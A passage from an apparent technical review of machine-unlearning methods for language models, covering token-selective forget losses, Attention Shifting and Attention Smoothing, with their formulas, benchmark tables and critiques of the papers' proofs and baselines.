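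L_TPO = −(2/β) log σ(βd) − log π(ȳ|x)

Here d is the average amount by which the logits of the unwanted tokens have fallen since the start, and ȳ stands for the general words. The derivative of the first term with respect to one of the n unwanted logits is 2σ(−βd)/n, which starts at 1/n and shrinks as the logits fall. The rivals' logits do not appear in this term, so it doesn't raise them directly. However, a model could reduce this term by lowering all its logits by the same amount, which would leave every probability unchanged.

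On the ten-author task, Zhou and colleagues report these scores for Llama-2-7B, with ChatGPT selecting the words:

| Forget loss | Forget Quality, all words | Utility, all words | Forget Quality, selected words | Utility, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| TPO | – | – | 0.96 | 0.67 |
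| GA + retain loss | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| TPO + retain loss | – | – | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Selecting the fact-bearing tokens recovered much of the utility lost under GA, but Forget Quality stayed near zero. The clearest gain was for NPO with a retain loss, where selection raised Forget Quality from 0.22 to 0.79 without lowering utility. On Llama-3.2-3B, selection raised the same method's Forget Quality from 0.22 to 0.71 but lowered utility from 0.60 to 0.44. Without a retain loss, selection reduced NPO's Forget Quality on that model from 0.63 to 0.02.

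TPO's results were weaker on MUSE's news articles, where Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT to select words. On questions about the articles the model should have forgotten, TPO with a retain loss scored 54.7 and NPO with a retain loss scored 45.0, compared with 63.7 before unlearning and 31.7 for a retrained model. But TPO came much closer than NPO to the retrained model on the test for signs that a model was trained on the text. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that selecting words may not suit hazardous knowledge like that in WMDP, which is spread over whole passages.

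### Other ways to find the tokens

Several methods choose tokens without sending the forget set to ChatGPT, which helps when the text is private. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares two assistant models, one with knowledge of the full data and one trained only on the retain set, and selects the tokens on which they diverge. It then applies GA to the five-token sequences around each selected token, which brings many function tokens back into the loss.

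Other methods choose tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction at each token's own position. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) penalises high-entropy tokens most, because a name such as "Carmen" has more plausible alternatives than "the". *ALTER* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for WMDP text, with high entropy at connectives such as "however" and low entropy at words that carry knowledge. Both may be correct, since a sentence can continue in many ways where "however" appears, and a model that has memorised a name predicts it with low entropy. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) combines entropy with a separate score for how strongly a token is tied to the knowledge, then applies GA or NPO to the top-ranked fraction.

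### Learning the weights

Yüce and colleagues aim to penalise only tokens with low retain conflict, but calculating that conflict directly would require a full optimisation for every token. Their method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns the weights during unlearning. It gives each token the weight

g = σ(w · h)

where h is the model's internal vector at that token and w is a single learned vector, shared by all tokens. Since w starts at zero, every weight starts at ½. Training alternates between updating the model with the weights fixed and updating w with the model frozen. The forget loss is the sum over tokens of

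g · p^(βg) · log p

where p is the token's probability. Two penalties push each weight towards 0 or 1 and hold the average weight near a preset budget, and cross-entropy on the retain set protects other knowledge.

The factor p^(βg) should weaken the push against a token as the token becomes less probable, as in the weighted GA of Wang and colleagues. But the loss as written has its minimum at p = e^(−1/β) for a token with weight 1. With the β of 7 that Yüce and colleagues used on TOFU, this is a probability of 0.87, at which the model would have forgotten hardly anything. Their code presumably treats the factor as a constant when it computes gradients, so that training always pushes the token's probability down.

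Updating the model and the weights w together is important. When Yüce and colleagues trained w on the original model alone, the weights did not single out the fact, because that model predicts every memorised token almost perfectly. On a model trained only on the retain set, the same procedure picked out the words that answered the question. ATWU gradually moves the model from its original state towards that of the retain-only model.

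They then used several methods to rank the tokens in TOFU answers and compared the rankings with Zhou and colleagues' labels, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. ATWU scored 75. Marking nouns, the nearest equivalent to the tagger in AS, scored about 67, and so did ranking tokens by entropy, with the highest first. Comparing two assistant models scored between 54 and 63.

GPT-5.4-mini graded the model's answers to measure unlearning. Unlearning quality is the percentage of its original score that the model loses on forget-set questions minus the percentage it loses on retain-set questions. The forget-set score uses the model's most revealing answer across several rewordings of each question. With 20 TOFU authors to forget and Llama-3.1-8B, ATWU scored 91.7, against 22.4 for GradDiff, 43.0 for NPO and 62.8 for SimNPO. But RMU, which disrupts the model's internal vectors on forget-set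 text and selects no tokens, reached 85.9 after careful tuning. With only two authors to forget, ATWU had too few examples to learn from and scored 50.0, below DPO's 70.6. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, learned weights raised NPO's score from 8.5 to 18.9 and SimNPO's from 22.1 to 37.8, while ATWU with its own loss scored 58.7.

Yüce and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B, again with 20 authors, separate the choice of tokens from the choice of loss. The saturated loss is GA with the fading factor p^β, and every entry includes a retain loss:

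| Tokens penalised | Unlearning quality, GA | Unlearning quality, saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Weighted by ATWU's scores | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues' labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Good labels improved GA, but it still scored below the saturated loss applied to every token and well below ordinary NPO, which scored 54.6. The labels helped far more with a loss whose gradient shrinks as unlearning proceeds. Full ATWU, which also puts the weight in the exponent, scored 78.1 without any labels.

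### A missing baseline for attention methods

In Tan and colleagues' comparison, AS uses a tagger to pick out the content words, while GA and NPO penalise the whole answer. An advantage for AS could therefore come from acting on attention, selecting tokens, or both. Token selection plausibly explains at least part of the gain, because Zhou and colleagues, who also used Llama-2-7B on TOFU, found that selection alone greatly improved results with several loss functions.

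A fairer test would apply NPO or the saturated loss only to the content words of each answer, chosen by the same tagger and with the same retain set. GA alone would be too weak a comparison because it gained so little from good labels. The comparison still wouldn't be exact, since these losses cover only the answer, while AS also suppresses attention to words in the question. A second test could run AS with a random 60% of the tokens. If that worked nearly as well as the tagger's choice, the benefit would have little to do with identifying the fact-bearing tokens.

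## Attention Shifting: training attention away from chosen tokens

Tan and colleagues presented Attention Shifting (AS) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Given a list of tokens to suppress, AS edits a record of the model's attention weights and trains the model to reproduce the edited weights. The loss contains no output probabilities, so training stops the model from answering "Brussels" only indirectly, by changing its attention.

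### Building the target

The original model reads a forget-set example, and AS takes the attention weights aᵢⱼ from every head in every layer. It multiplies the weights on the chosen tokens by 1 − λ, then divides each row by its new total so that the row again sums to 1:

âᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(1 − λmⱼ) / Σₖ aᵢₖ(1 − λmₖ)

Here mⱼ is 1 if token j is on the list and 0 otherwise. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of suppression. It is unrelated to the λ that weighted the forget loss in the general unlearning formula.

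Suppose a head's attention row is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, and the first two tokens are fact-bearing. With λ = 0.6, their weights are multiplied by 0.4 and become 0.2 and 0.12, while the other two stay at 0.1. Dividing by the new total, 0.52, gives 0.385, 0.231, 0.192 and 0.192. The combined share of the fact-bearing tokens falls from 0.80 to about 0.62, a drop of less than a quarter, because the division restores much of what the multiplication removed. With λ = 0.99, the row becomes 0.024, 0.014, 0.481, 0.481, and the combined share is about 0.04.

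The ratio between the two fact-bearing tokens stays 5:3, and the ratio between the others stays 1:1. If every token in a row were on the list, the factors would cancel and the row would not change, so Tan and colleagues never select all the tokens of an example.

This operation predates AS. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) applies it at inference, without training, to make a model attend more to passages a user has highlighted by scaling down the attention weights on everything else. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) shows that scaling and renormalising the weights is equivalent to adding the logarithm of the scaling factor to the attention scores before the softmax. For AS, this means adding log(1 − λ) to the score of each chosen token, which is −0.92 at λ = 0.6 and −4.6 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1 it would be minus infinity, which blocks attention to the token completely, as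 Geva and colleagues did to trace how facts travel through a model.

Steering a running model requires someone to mark the relevant words in every prompt. AS instead trains the change into the model, which should shift its attention without those marks when a question concerns the forgotten subject.

### How strong the suppression must be

Tan and colleagues tried five values of λ on TOFU. They measured forgetting with ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. The second column below applies each λ to the invented row above, and the other columns are their results:

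| λ | Fact-bearing share in the example row | Change in ROUGE-L, forget set | Change in ROUGE-L, altered questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | – | – | – |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | −69.3% | −63.9% | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | −73.2% | −69.6% | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | −86.6% | −79.3% | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | −89.8% | −83.7% | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −98.8% | −97.9% | 0.00 |

At λ = 0.2, the example row barely changes, but ROUGE-L fell by more than two-thirds. Replacing "Brussels, Belgium" with "London, England" in the answer about Desmet would lower ROUGE-L by only about 29%, because five of the seven words would still match. Even weak suppression must therefore have changed much more of the typical answer than the fact itself.

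Tan and colleagues explain that small changes to attention in the lower layers spread and grow on their way to the output. The vectors that attention moves between tokens can drift further from their original values with each layer. If training succeeds, the changes can't grow in the attention weights themselves, because AS computes the target for every layer from the original model, so each layer's weights should differ from the original by only one application of λ.

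The hallucination rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to be coherent but false. It stays between 0.48 and 0.62 up to λ = 0.8, then drops to 0 at λ = 0.99. The drop is sudden partly because the tested values are unevenly spaced. λ = 0.8 adds −1.6 to the attention scores and λ = 0.99 adds −4.6, so the last step is nearly twice as long as all the earlier ones together. Tan and colleagues report no results in between, so the hallucination rate is unknown at, for example, λ = 0.95, where the fact-bearing share in the example row would be 0.17.

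They suggest that moderate suppression causes hallucination by flattening attention, which leaves the model without a clear focus. The example row is flattest at λ = 0.8 (0.28, 0.17, 0.28, 0.28), and at λ = 0.99 attention is concentrated again, now on the function tokens. However, the hallucination rate was highest at λ = 0.2, where the row has hardly flattened. Their other explanation, that the model still picks up cues from content words, fits the results better. In the example row, the fact-bearing tokens still have almost half the attention at λ = 0.8.

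The best λ may also differ between models. Tan and colleagues tuned these settings on Llama-2-7B, and Qian and colleagues later found that AS caused much weaker forgetting on newer models.

### The suppression loss

The forget loss in AS measures how far the model's current attention is from the edited target:

L_suppress = Σ over layers and heads of KL(A_current ‖ A_suppressed)

AS averages this over the forget set. For one row, the KL divergence is Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ/âⱼ), where aⱼ is now the current weight. Before training, the current weights equal the original ones, so the example row's divergence is 0.08 with λ = 0.6 and 2.11 with λ = 0.99. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads each, so the loss compares 1,024 pairs of attention matrices for every example.

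Training changes the weights by changing the scores sₖ that go into the softmax. Since ∂aⱼ/∂sₖ is aₖ(1 − aₖ) for j = k and −aⱼaₖ otherwise, the derivative of the row's divergence is

∂KL/∂sₖ = aₖ [ log(aₖ/âₖ) − KL ]

For the example row with λ = 0.6, the derivatives at the start are 0.092, 0.055, −0.073 and −0.073. Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it lowers those of the two fact-bearing tokens and raises the other two. As the row approaches the target, each ratio aₖ/âₖ approaches 1 and both terms in the bracket approach 0, so the derivatives vanish and the updates shrink to nothing.

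The suppression loss reaches its minimum at finite attention scores, whereas GA's loss has no minimum and NPO's approaches its minimum only as the answer's probability goes to zero. This requires λ to be less than 1. At λ = 1, the target would give some tokens a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax cannot do, and the divergence from that target would be infinite.

Tan and colleagues write the gradient in terms of the attention weights, with a factor of 1 + log(a/â) for each entry. They explain that training lowers an entry when this factor is large and positive and raises it when the factor is negative. But an entry can also rise when its factor is positive. In the example with λ = 0.6, the factor for a function token is 1 + log(0.1/0.192), or about 0.35, yet training has to raise that token's weight. Because each row sums to 1, adding the same constant to every factor in a row has no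 effect, and only the differences between those factors determine which weights rise.

The target also preserves the original proportions among the attention weights on tokens that AS does not suppress. Matching it therefore ties part of the model's behaviour on the forget set to the original model, which GA's loss does not do. This may be why the model did not collapse when Tan and colleagues trained it with the suppression loss alone. When they compared the methods using different amounts of retained data, they could also run AS until it converged, but had to record GA's results as soon as accuracy on the forget set fell below 0.2.

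A loss can have a minimum in the attention weights and still produce a model that answers badly. The loss with λ = 0.2 also has such a minimum, and the model trained with it hallucinated in 62% of its answers. Training may also fail to reach the minimum, because a limited number of trainable weights must match the targets of all heads on all examples, and the retain loss affects the same weights.

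### The retain loss and its missing formula

For retained text, AS uses a second target, A_reinforced, which gives more attention to the important tokens than the original model did:

L_retain = Σ over layers and heads of KL(A_reinforced ‖ A_current)

The two distributions are in the opposite order to the suppression loss. The derivative with respect to a score is aₖ − ãₖ, where ãₖ is the target weight. If the model has nearly stopped attending to a name in retained text, this derivative is large and training restores the attention. With the order used in the suppression loss, the derivative would contain a factor of aₖ, which would make the correction tiny in that case.

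It is unclear how much attention A_reinforced adds. The main text describes AS as "slightly" enhancing the weights on important tokens, but neither the appendices nor Tan and colleagues' conference slides give a formula. A natural guess is to reuse the suppression formula with a factor slightly above 1 in place of 1 − λ. A factor of 1.1 would raise the combined share in the example row from 0.80 to 0.81. Anyone reimplementing AS has to decide whether to boost the original attention or only preserve it, and choose the factor accordingly. The choice could matter because a boost would counteract suppression that spills over from the forget set.

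Tan and colleagues tried replacing this retain loss with cross-entropy or with the KL divergence between output distributions. Neither consistently improved the model's utility, and they conclude that the attention-based retain loss is essential. Another possible explanation is that, unless the experiment rescaled the losses, the output-based retain losses were too small relative to the suppression loss to have much effect. As printed, the suppression loss is a sum over all heads, so it would start above 2,000 if a typical row resembled the example with λ = 0.99, while the cross-entropy on a memorised answer is close to 0.

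The combination is meant to teach the model when to withdraw attention and when not to. In one test, where the forget and retain sets partly overlapped, the model was trained to forget the birth of Jaime Vasquez, another of TOFU's invented authors. Asked about it afterward, the model wrote "Jaime was born on" and then garbled text. It still gave the date of birth of another author, Chukwu Akabueze, and still said that Vasquez takes part in literary festivals and workshops.

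If AS had just stopped the model from attending to Vasquez's name, the model should have lost both facts about him. But the answer about festivals is weak evidence, because a model that knew nothing about Vasquez could guess that an author attends them. Akabueze's exact date of birth would be much harder to guess. These answers are single examples, so they don't show how often AS separates related facts.

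### Balancing the two losses

The full loss is

L_AS = α · L_suppress + (1 − α) · L_retain

Tan and colleagues compared four fixed values of α with a dynamic schedule. They label the results as percentage changes, but the numbers make sense only as raw ROUGE-L scores. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.68 on neighbouring knowledge.

| α | Forget set | Altered questions about the forget set | Neighbouring knowledge |
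|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Dynamic | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

From the first row to the fourth, the weight of suppression relative to retention falls by a factor of 16, but the score for neighbouring knowledge rises by only 0.04. This is roughly what one would expect if the adapters can nearly match both targets at once, because a model that matched both perfectly would minimise the total for any α.

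The dynamic schedule gained another 0.08 over the best fixed value and scored higher than the original model. It gives the suppression loss more weight while that loss dominates and less once forgetting has stabilised. Tan and colleagues give no formula for it either. This is a problem for anyone trying to reproduce their results, because only the dynamic schedule comes close to the 0.73 that AS scored on neighbouring knowledge in their main TOFU experiment.

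Tan and colleagues explain its advantage by comparing the gradients of the suppression loss and the retain loss. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Early in training it fell to about −0.3, so a step that reduced the suppression loss tended to increase the retain loss. Later it rose towards 0, which they think shows that the model was learning a "soft boundary" between what to forget and what to keep.

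The rise could also come from noise. As both losses approach their minima, the gradients shrink, and random differences between batches make up a larger share of them. Two random vectors with millions of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the similarity would drift towards 0 even if the two losses still conflicted. Cosine similarity ignores the gradients' lengths, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

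### Where the adapters go

AS freezes the original weights and trains only adapters, small sets of added weights. Tan and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. They considered modifying the attention matrix directly, but its size grows with the square of the text's length, so they attach the adapters to the projections that produce the queries (Q) and keys (K). Training still requires the full attention matrices to compute the loss.

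The adapters have about 12 million parameters according to the paper's introduction and 16.8 million according to an appendix, compared with 6.8 billion frozen parameters. The larger number matches the 33.6 MB listed for adapters on Q and K, since the model's 16-bit format uses two bytes per parameter. AS needed 20 epochs of training, which comes to only a few dozen updates with 100 examples to forget, 100 to retain, and an effective batch size of 64.

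They also tried the adapters in other places, including the value projection (V) and the output projection (O), which combines the results of a layer's heads:

| Adapters on | Change in accuracy, forgotten facts | Change in accuracy, retained data | Size | Extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q and K | −98.8% | −1.6% | 33.6 MB | 0 |
| Q | −87.6% | −0.9% | 16.8 MB | 2 |
| K | −89.7% | −1.2% | 16.8 MB | 3 |
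| V | −97.9% | −1.8% | 16.8 MB | 2 |
| O | −58.2% | −20.4% | 16.8 MB | 13 |

The difference between V and the combination of Q and K is probably too small to mean anything. The experiment on how many tokens to suppress appears to include the same default configuration as the first row here, but its scores there differ by a few points on both measures.

The same adapter settings also worked on a larger model, LLaMA-13B, which Tan and colleagues first fine-tuned on PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions and answers. Unlearning between 2% and 10% of that material lowered ROUGE-L on the unlearned portion by 93 to 98% and changed the score on the rest by at most 1.3%. However, the fine-tuning had trained only adapters on the four attention projections, so everything the model had newly learned was in its attention layers. Much of what a model learns in ordinary training is in its feed-forward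 layers, so the fine-tuned knowledge may be unusually easy to remove by adjusting attention.

### Do the attention weights do the work?

Queries and keys affect the rest of the model only through the attention weights, so if the adapters are on Q and K and everything else is frozen, all of the forgetting must come from changed attention weights. The same would be true of GA or NPO with adapters in the same place, so this doesn't show that the suppression loss is a better guide to which weights to change. Training GA and NPO with adapters on Q and K alone would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of where the adapters are placed.

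The V adapters also succeed, which further complicates the account. A layer's attention weights don't depend on its values, so these adapters can't change the attention weights in their own layer. They change the layer's output, which later layers use to compute their queries and keys. Training can therefore reduce the suppression loss in every layer except the first, where the attention weights depend only on the input tokens and frozen matrices.

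The adapters also change the information that attention carries. The model might forget because its later layers attend to other tokens, as the loss trains them to, or because the vector at "Desmet" no longer supplies anything useful to a head that still attends to it. Tan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that changing the values suppresses the content itself. If so, the model may not forget through the attention weights, even though they define the training target.

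Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can forget while their attention stays much the same. In *SIEVE*, Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026) put adapters on the value projections of every layer and trained them to push the values towards zero on the forget set, combining this with gradient ascent and two retain losses. On questions about images of people, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the forgotten details fell from 69.7% to 20.1%, while the attention maps in its last two layers changed only slightly.

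GA was important to that result. Without it, accuracy on the forgotten details was still 64.4%, and without the value suppression it was 57.4%. AS has no such term, so its V adapters may have caused forgetting in a different way. Goh and colleagues also derive a bound on how a change to one layer's values can propagate through later layers, which is consistent with an indirect effect on attention.

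The result for the output projection is harder to explain. Adapters on O have the same number of parameters as those on V and, like them, can affect attention only in later layers. Yet they removed far less of the targeted knowledge than the V adapters and did over ten times as much damage to the rest. Evidently, AS does not become selective just by changing what a layer passes on to reduce the suppression loss, and where the change happens also matters.

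A direct test would run the unlearned model with the original attention weights restored. If the V-adapted model still failed to name Brussels, the altered values would be responsible, and if the answer returned, the altered attention weights would be. *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (2026), which introduces Attention Decoupling Unlearning (ADU), includes a similar check, which exchanges internal activations after training to find which computation produces the forgetting. Tan and colleagues report no such check for AS. They do show a heatmap in which attention has moved from words such as "Vasquez", "chef" and "father" to function words and sentence boundaries. The heatmap confirms that training moved the attention in that example, but it doesn't show the effect of the V adapters.

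## Attention Smoothing: learning from a copy with flattened attention

Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU) is based on the idea that a model needs sharply focused attention to recall a fact. Zare Zade and colleagues (ICLR 2026) flatten the attention in a copy of the model and freeze that copy as a teacher. They then train the original model, the student, to match the teacher's output probabilities on the forget set, while a retain loss protects the student's other knowledge.

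### Flattening the teacher's attention

The teacher has the same weights as the original model. Its only difference is that every head in every layer divides its attention scores by a temperature τ, greater than 1, before applying the softmax:

aⱼ(τ) = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

Here is the effect on a head with the scores (or logits) 4, 1, 0 and 0 for four words of the sentence about Desmet:

| τ | "Desmet" | "born" | "was" | "in" |
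|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2.3 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Dividing the scores by τ is equivalent to raising each original weight to the power 1/τ and rescaling the row to sum to 1. For fixed scores, a finite temperature therefore never changes the ranking of the tokens. "Desmet" still receives the most attention at τ = 2.3, whereas AS at its strongest setting moves nearly all the attention to function tokens.

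A lemma by Zare Zade and colleagues states how fast each weight moves:

daⱼ/dτ = aⱼ(s̄ − sⱼ)/τ²

Here s̄ is the average score, weighted by each token's current attention. As the temperature rises, tokens that score above this average lose attention and tokens below it gain. In the example, s̄ is 3.73 at τ = 1, so only "Desmet" loses attention, at a rate of 0.25 per unit of τ. "Born" gains at a rate of 0.12 and the two function tokens at 0.06 each. A second lemma shows that the entropy of the row grows at a rate equal to the variance of the scores divided by τ³. Since variance is never negative, raising the temperature never makes the row sharper.

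Both lemmas assume fixed scores, but in the teacher only the first layer's scores are fixed. Later layers receive vectors that have already passed through flattened attention, so their scores also differ from the original ones. These changes can build up from layer to layer, unlike in the targets that AS uses.

The same temperature also flattens attention more in a longer text. If the example had 50 zero-score tokens instead of two, raising τ from 1 to 2.3 would reduce the weight on "Desmet" from 0.51 to 0.10.

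### Matching the teacher's predictions

The forget loss compares the two models' next-token distributions at every position t of a forget-set answer:

L_ASU = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( p_teacher(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

As with the KL retain loss, the gradient on each token's logit is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. If the student gives "Brussels" a probability of 0.9 after "born in" and the teacher gives it 0.15, the gradient is 0.75, so gradient descent lowers the logit. The gradient shrinks as the student's probability approaches 0.15. For "was", the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.95, a difference of 0.04. ASU therefore needs no list of fact-bearing tokens, as long as flattening attention changes predictions of facts much more than predictions of function words.

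Zare Zade and colleagues describe this objective as bounded. It cannot fall below 0, and it reaches 0 when the student's predictions equal the teacher's, so training has a definite point at which it can stop. Matching the teacher also limits the forgetting, because if the teacher still answers "Brussels", a student that matches it perfectly will too.

Yuan and colleagues' maximum-entropy loss also has a fixed target, a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary at every position. It trains the model to give "was" the same probability as every other token, whereas ASU's teacher should still assign a higher probability to grammatical continuations.

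The student could match the teacher exactly by dividing all its query matrices by τ, because this would divide every attention score by τ. But its attention would then be flatter on all text, including the retain set. The retain loss, either cross-entropy or the KL divergence from the original model, discourages this, so training has to find weights that reproduce the teacher's predictions about Desmet and the original model's predictions about other authors.

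Zare Zade and colleagues balanced the two losses very differently across datasets, giving the forget loss a weight of 0.1 on TOFU, 0.3 or 0.4 on MUSE's news articles and 0.001 on its Harry Potter books. They varied the temperature much less, from 2.0 to 2.7 across all experiments, so a developer applying ASU to new material may have more trouble setting the weight than the temperature.

Raising a teacher's attention temperature predates Attention Smoothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Temperature Matters in Abstractive Summarization Distillation*, used it to train small models on summaries written by a larger one. Their teacher copied too much. On one news dataset, 56% of the four-word sequences in its summaries came straight from the article, compared with 15% in the reference summaries. In one example, its attention moved along the article one word at a time. With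 a higher temperature, the teacher copied less, and the small models usually learned to write better summaries. This fits the premise that reproducing exact words requires sharp attention, although here the words were in the input, so the model did not have to recall them from its weights.

They also tried changing the student's temperature, but this did not work, probably because the student could easily adapt to it during training. ASU likewise leaves the student at the normal temperature.

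However, a teacher for unlearning doesn't need flattened attention. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate a teacher whose behaviour comes from text added to its prompt. Using such a teacher in ASU, with the same loss and retain set, would help show how much of ASU's success comes from attention smoothing and how much from imitating a fluent model.

### Do facts need sharper attention than grammar?

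Zare Zade and colleagues tested their premise on the TOFU answers in which GPT-4o had marked the factual words. They gave the teacher each question with its correct answer, raised τ in steps, and measured the loss and the entropy of the predictions separately for factual and function tokens.

Entropy rose on both factual and function tokens, so the teacher became less certain about both. The loss was higher on factual tokens than on function tokens, and it also rose faster there.

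The "function tokens" here include more than grammatical words. GPT-4o was instructed to mark only words that answer the question, and to leave out the author's name unless the question asks for it. In "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium", it would mark the two places, and her name would count among the function tokens. The model being tested has to copy her name from the question, which probably also requires focused attention. If so, including names raises the function group's loss, and the true gap between facts and grammar may be larger than the measured one.

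A more serious difficulty is that function tokens are easier to predict. Kim and colleagues' retain-only model could predict many tokens in answers about authors it was never trained on. Almost any damage to a model might therefore affect "Brussels" more than "was", even if the damage was not to its attention. Zare Zade and colleagues suggest that function words resist flattening because they are so frequent in the training text, while facts appear in only a small part of it. That would make function words resistant to other kinds of damage too.

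*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found that unlearning changes a model's predictions much more at knowledge tokens than at normal ones. This supports the division between facts and grammar, but not attention as its cause, because the paper measured only the change in output. A control for the ASU experiment could add noise to the feed-forward layers until the loss on function tokens rose by as much as it does under attention smoothing. If the loss on factual tokens rose less than it does under smoothing, attention would have a special role.

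### Choosing the temperature

Zare Zade and colleagues choose the temperature τ by looking at the teacher's output before they train the student. They double τ until the output is gibberish, which almost always happens above 4. Below that limit, they look for temperatures that raise the loss on the forget set but keep the text coherent, usually between 2 and 3. They then try values in this range for each task, and choose 2.3 for all three TOFU tasks.

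Their stability test covers the ten-author TOFU task. Forget efficacy is their own composite of five measures, among them the overlap with the true answer, the probability of the true answer and the variety of words in the output. It is distinct from TOFU's Forget Quality. These are the results with the KL retain loss, where higher is better for both scores:

| τ | Utility | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|
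| 2.0 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| 2.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| 2.4 | 72.3 | 79.8 |
| 2.6 | 71.7 | 81.1 |
| 2.8 | 71.3 | 81.4 |
| 3.0 | 71.2 | 75.7 |

As the temperature rises from 2.0 to 2.8, forget efficacy rises by 5.5 points and utility falls by 2.6. Zare Zade and colleagues call this range stable, and a developer who missed the best value by a few tenths would lose little. At 3.0, forget efficacy drops by almost six points while utility hardly changes. One possible reason is that the teacher starts to repeat itself at this temperature and the student learns to do the same, which would lower the score for variety.

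In the main experiment, utility was 74.2 at τ = 2.3, higher than at either 2.2 or 2.4. A smooth trend would give about 72.6, so differences of one or two points between runs may be noise.

If the temperature τ is much higher, the teacher becomes useless, because every head approaches a plain average of all the values up to its position and the model can no longer pick out the words it needs even to form a sentence. A student trained to match this teacher would learn to write gibberish about the forgotten authors, which ASU is supposed to avoid.

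### Smoothing only a few layers

Flattening all 32 layers is unnecessary. When Zare Zade and colleagues smoothed one layer at a time, at τ = 3.0, the loss rose clearly only for layers 3 to 8. Smoothing larger blocks of layers raised the loss more, but most of the increase still came from those six. The loss rose much more on factual tokens than on function tokens, whichever layers were smoothed.

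They then trained students with a teacher that had flattened attention only in layers 6, 7 and 8. Compared with smoothing in every layer, forget efficacy on the three TOFU tasks was at most 2.7 points lower, and utility was 1 to 2.4 points lower. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but utility fell in all six comparisons (three tasks with two retain losses), so smoothing fewer layers probably reduces utility slightly. One might have expected higher utility, since this teacher had 29 untouched layers.

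Zare Zade and colleagues relate the importance of these layers to earlier evidence that models store facts in shallow layers. But their experiment doesn't show where the facts are stored, because it leaves the feed-forward weights unchanged. Smoothing may instead disrupt the lookup, for example by preventing early attention from combining "Evelyn" and "Desmet" into one vector, so that the feed-forward layers can't match her full name to the stored facts. Disturbing an early layer also affects more of the later computation, but this can't fully explain the result, because layers 1 and 2 come even earlier and showed no comparable rise.

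The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that smoothing mainly stops upper-layer heads from extracting the answer. Geva and colleagues found the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, but they blocked only the last position's attention to the subject. Smoothing changes attention at every position, so the two experiments may have disrupted different steps of recall.

### What the proof assumes

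Zare Zade and colleagues also offer a theorem, according to which there is a range of temperatures where the teacher forgets the facts but remains fluent. They first argue informally that some suitable temperature must exist because infinite τ produces incoherent text. This doesn't follow, since grammar could fail before the facts do, or at the same temperature. The formal proof uses four assumptions:

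1. At a factual token, the model gives most of its attention to a few positions. Replacing this with uniform attention reduces the correct token's lead over each rival, measured in logits, by at least some amount m.
2. At a function token, small changes in the attention output cause only small changes in the correct token's logit, and flattening has little effect on it.
3. Before flattening, the correct fact has a positive lead over all its rivals.
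4. The model's vectors and logits change continuously with τ.

The last two conditions are mild, since a model that has memorised the answers normally satisfies the third and standard transformer layers satisfy the fourth. The first two contain the claim that facts need sharp attention and function words do not.

From these assumptions, Zare Zade and colleagues derive that the teacher forgets the facts above some temperature τ_F and remains fluent below another, τ_G. A usable range exists only if τ_F is no higher than τ_G. They do not prove this inequality, but say that it reflects the structure of the assumptions. Their argument for fluency establishes only that function-token predictions change little while τ is close enough to 1, and by continuity the same is true of factual tokens. The conclusion therefore depends on assuming that the teacher loses facts at a lower temperature than grammar,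 which is essentially what the theorem was meant to show.

The argument that flattening attention causes forgetting also has a gap. If the logit for "Brussels" starts 5 above the next highest and uniform attention reduces that lead by 2, "Brussels" is still ahead by 3. The proof needs the reduction to be larger than the starting lead, but the assumptions only set a minimum for each and never compare them. The proof also treats the attention output as if it directly determined the logits, ignoring the layers in between.

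Even if this step held, the guarantee would be weak. It only caps the correct token's probability at 1/(1 + e^(m/2)), which is 0.27 for m = 2, so someone who asked the same question several times could easily get the right answer. The theorem also covers only the teacher, which the student may match imperfectly. The case for ASU therefore depends on the experiments, which do show the model losing facts before grammar on TOFU.

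### Where the trained model changes

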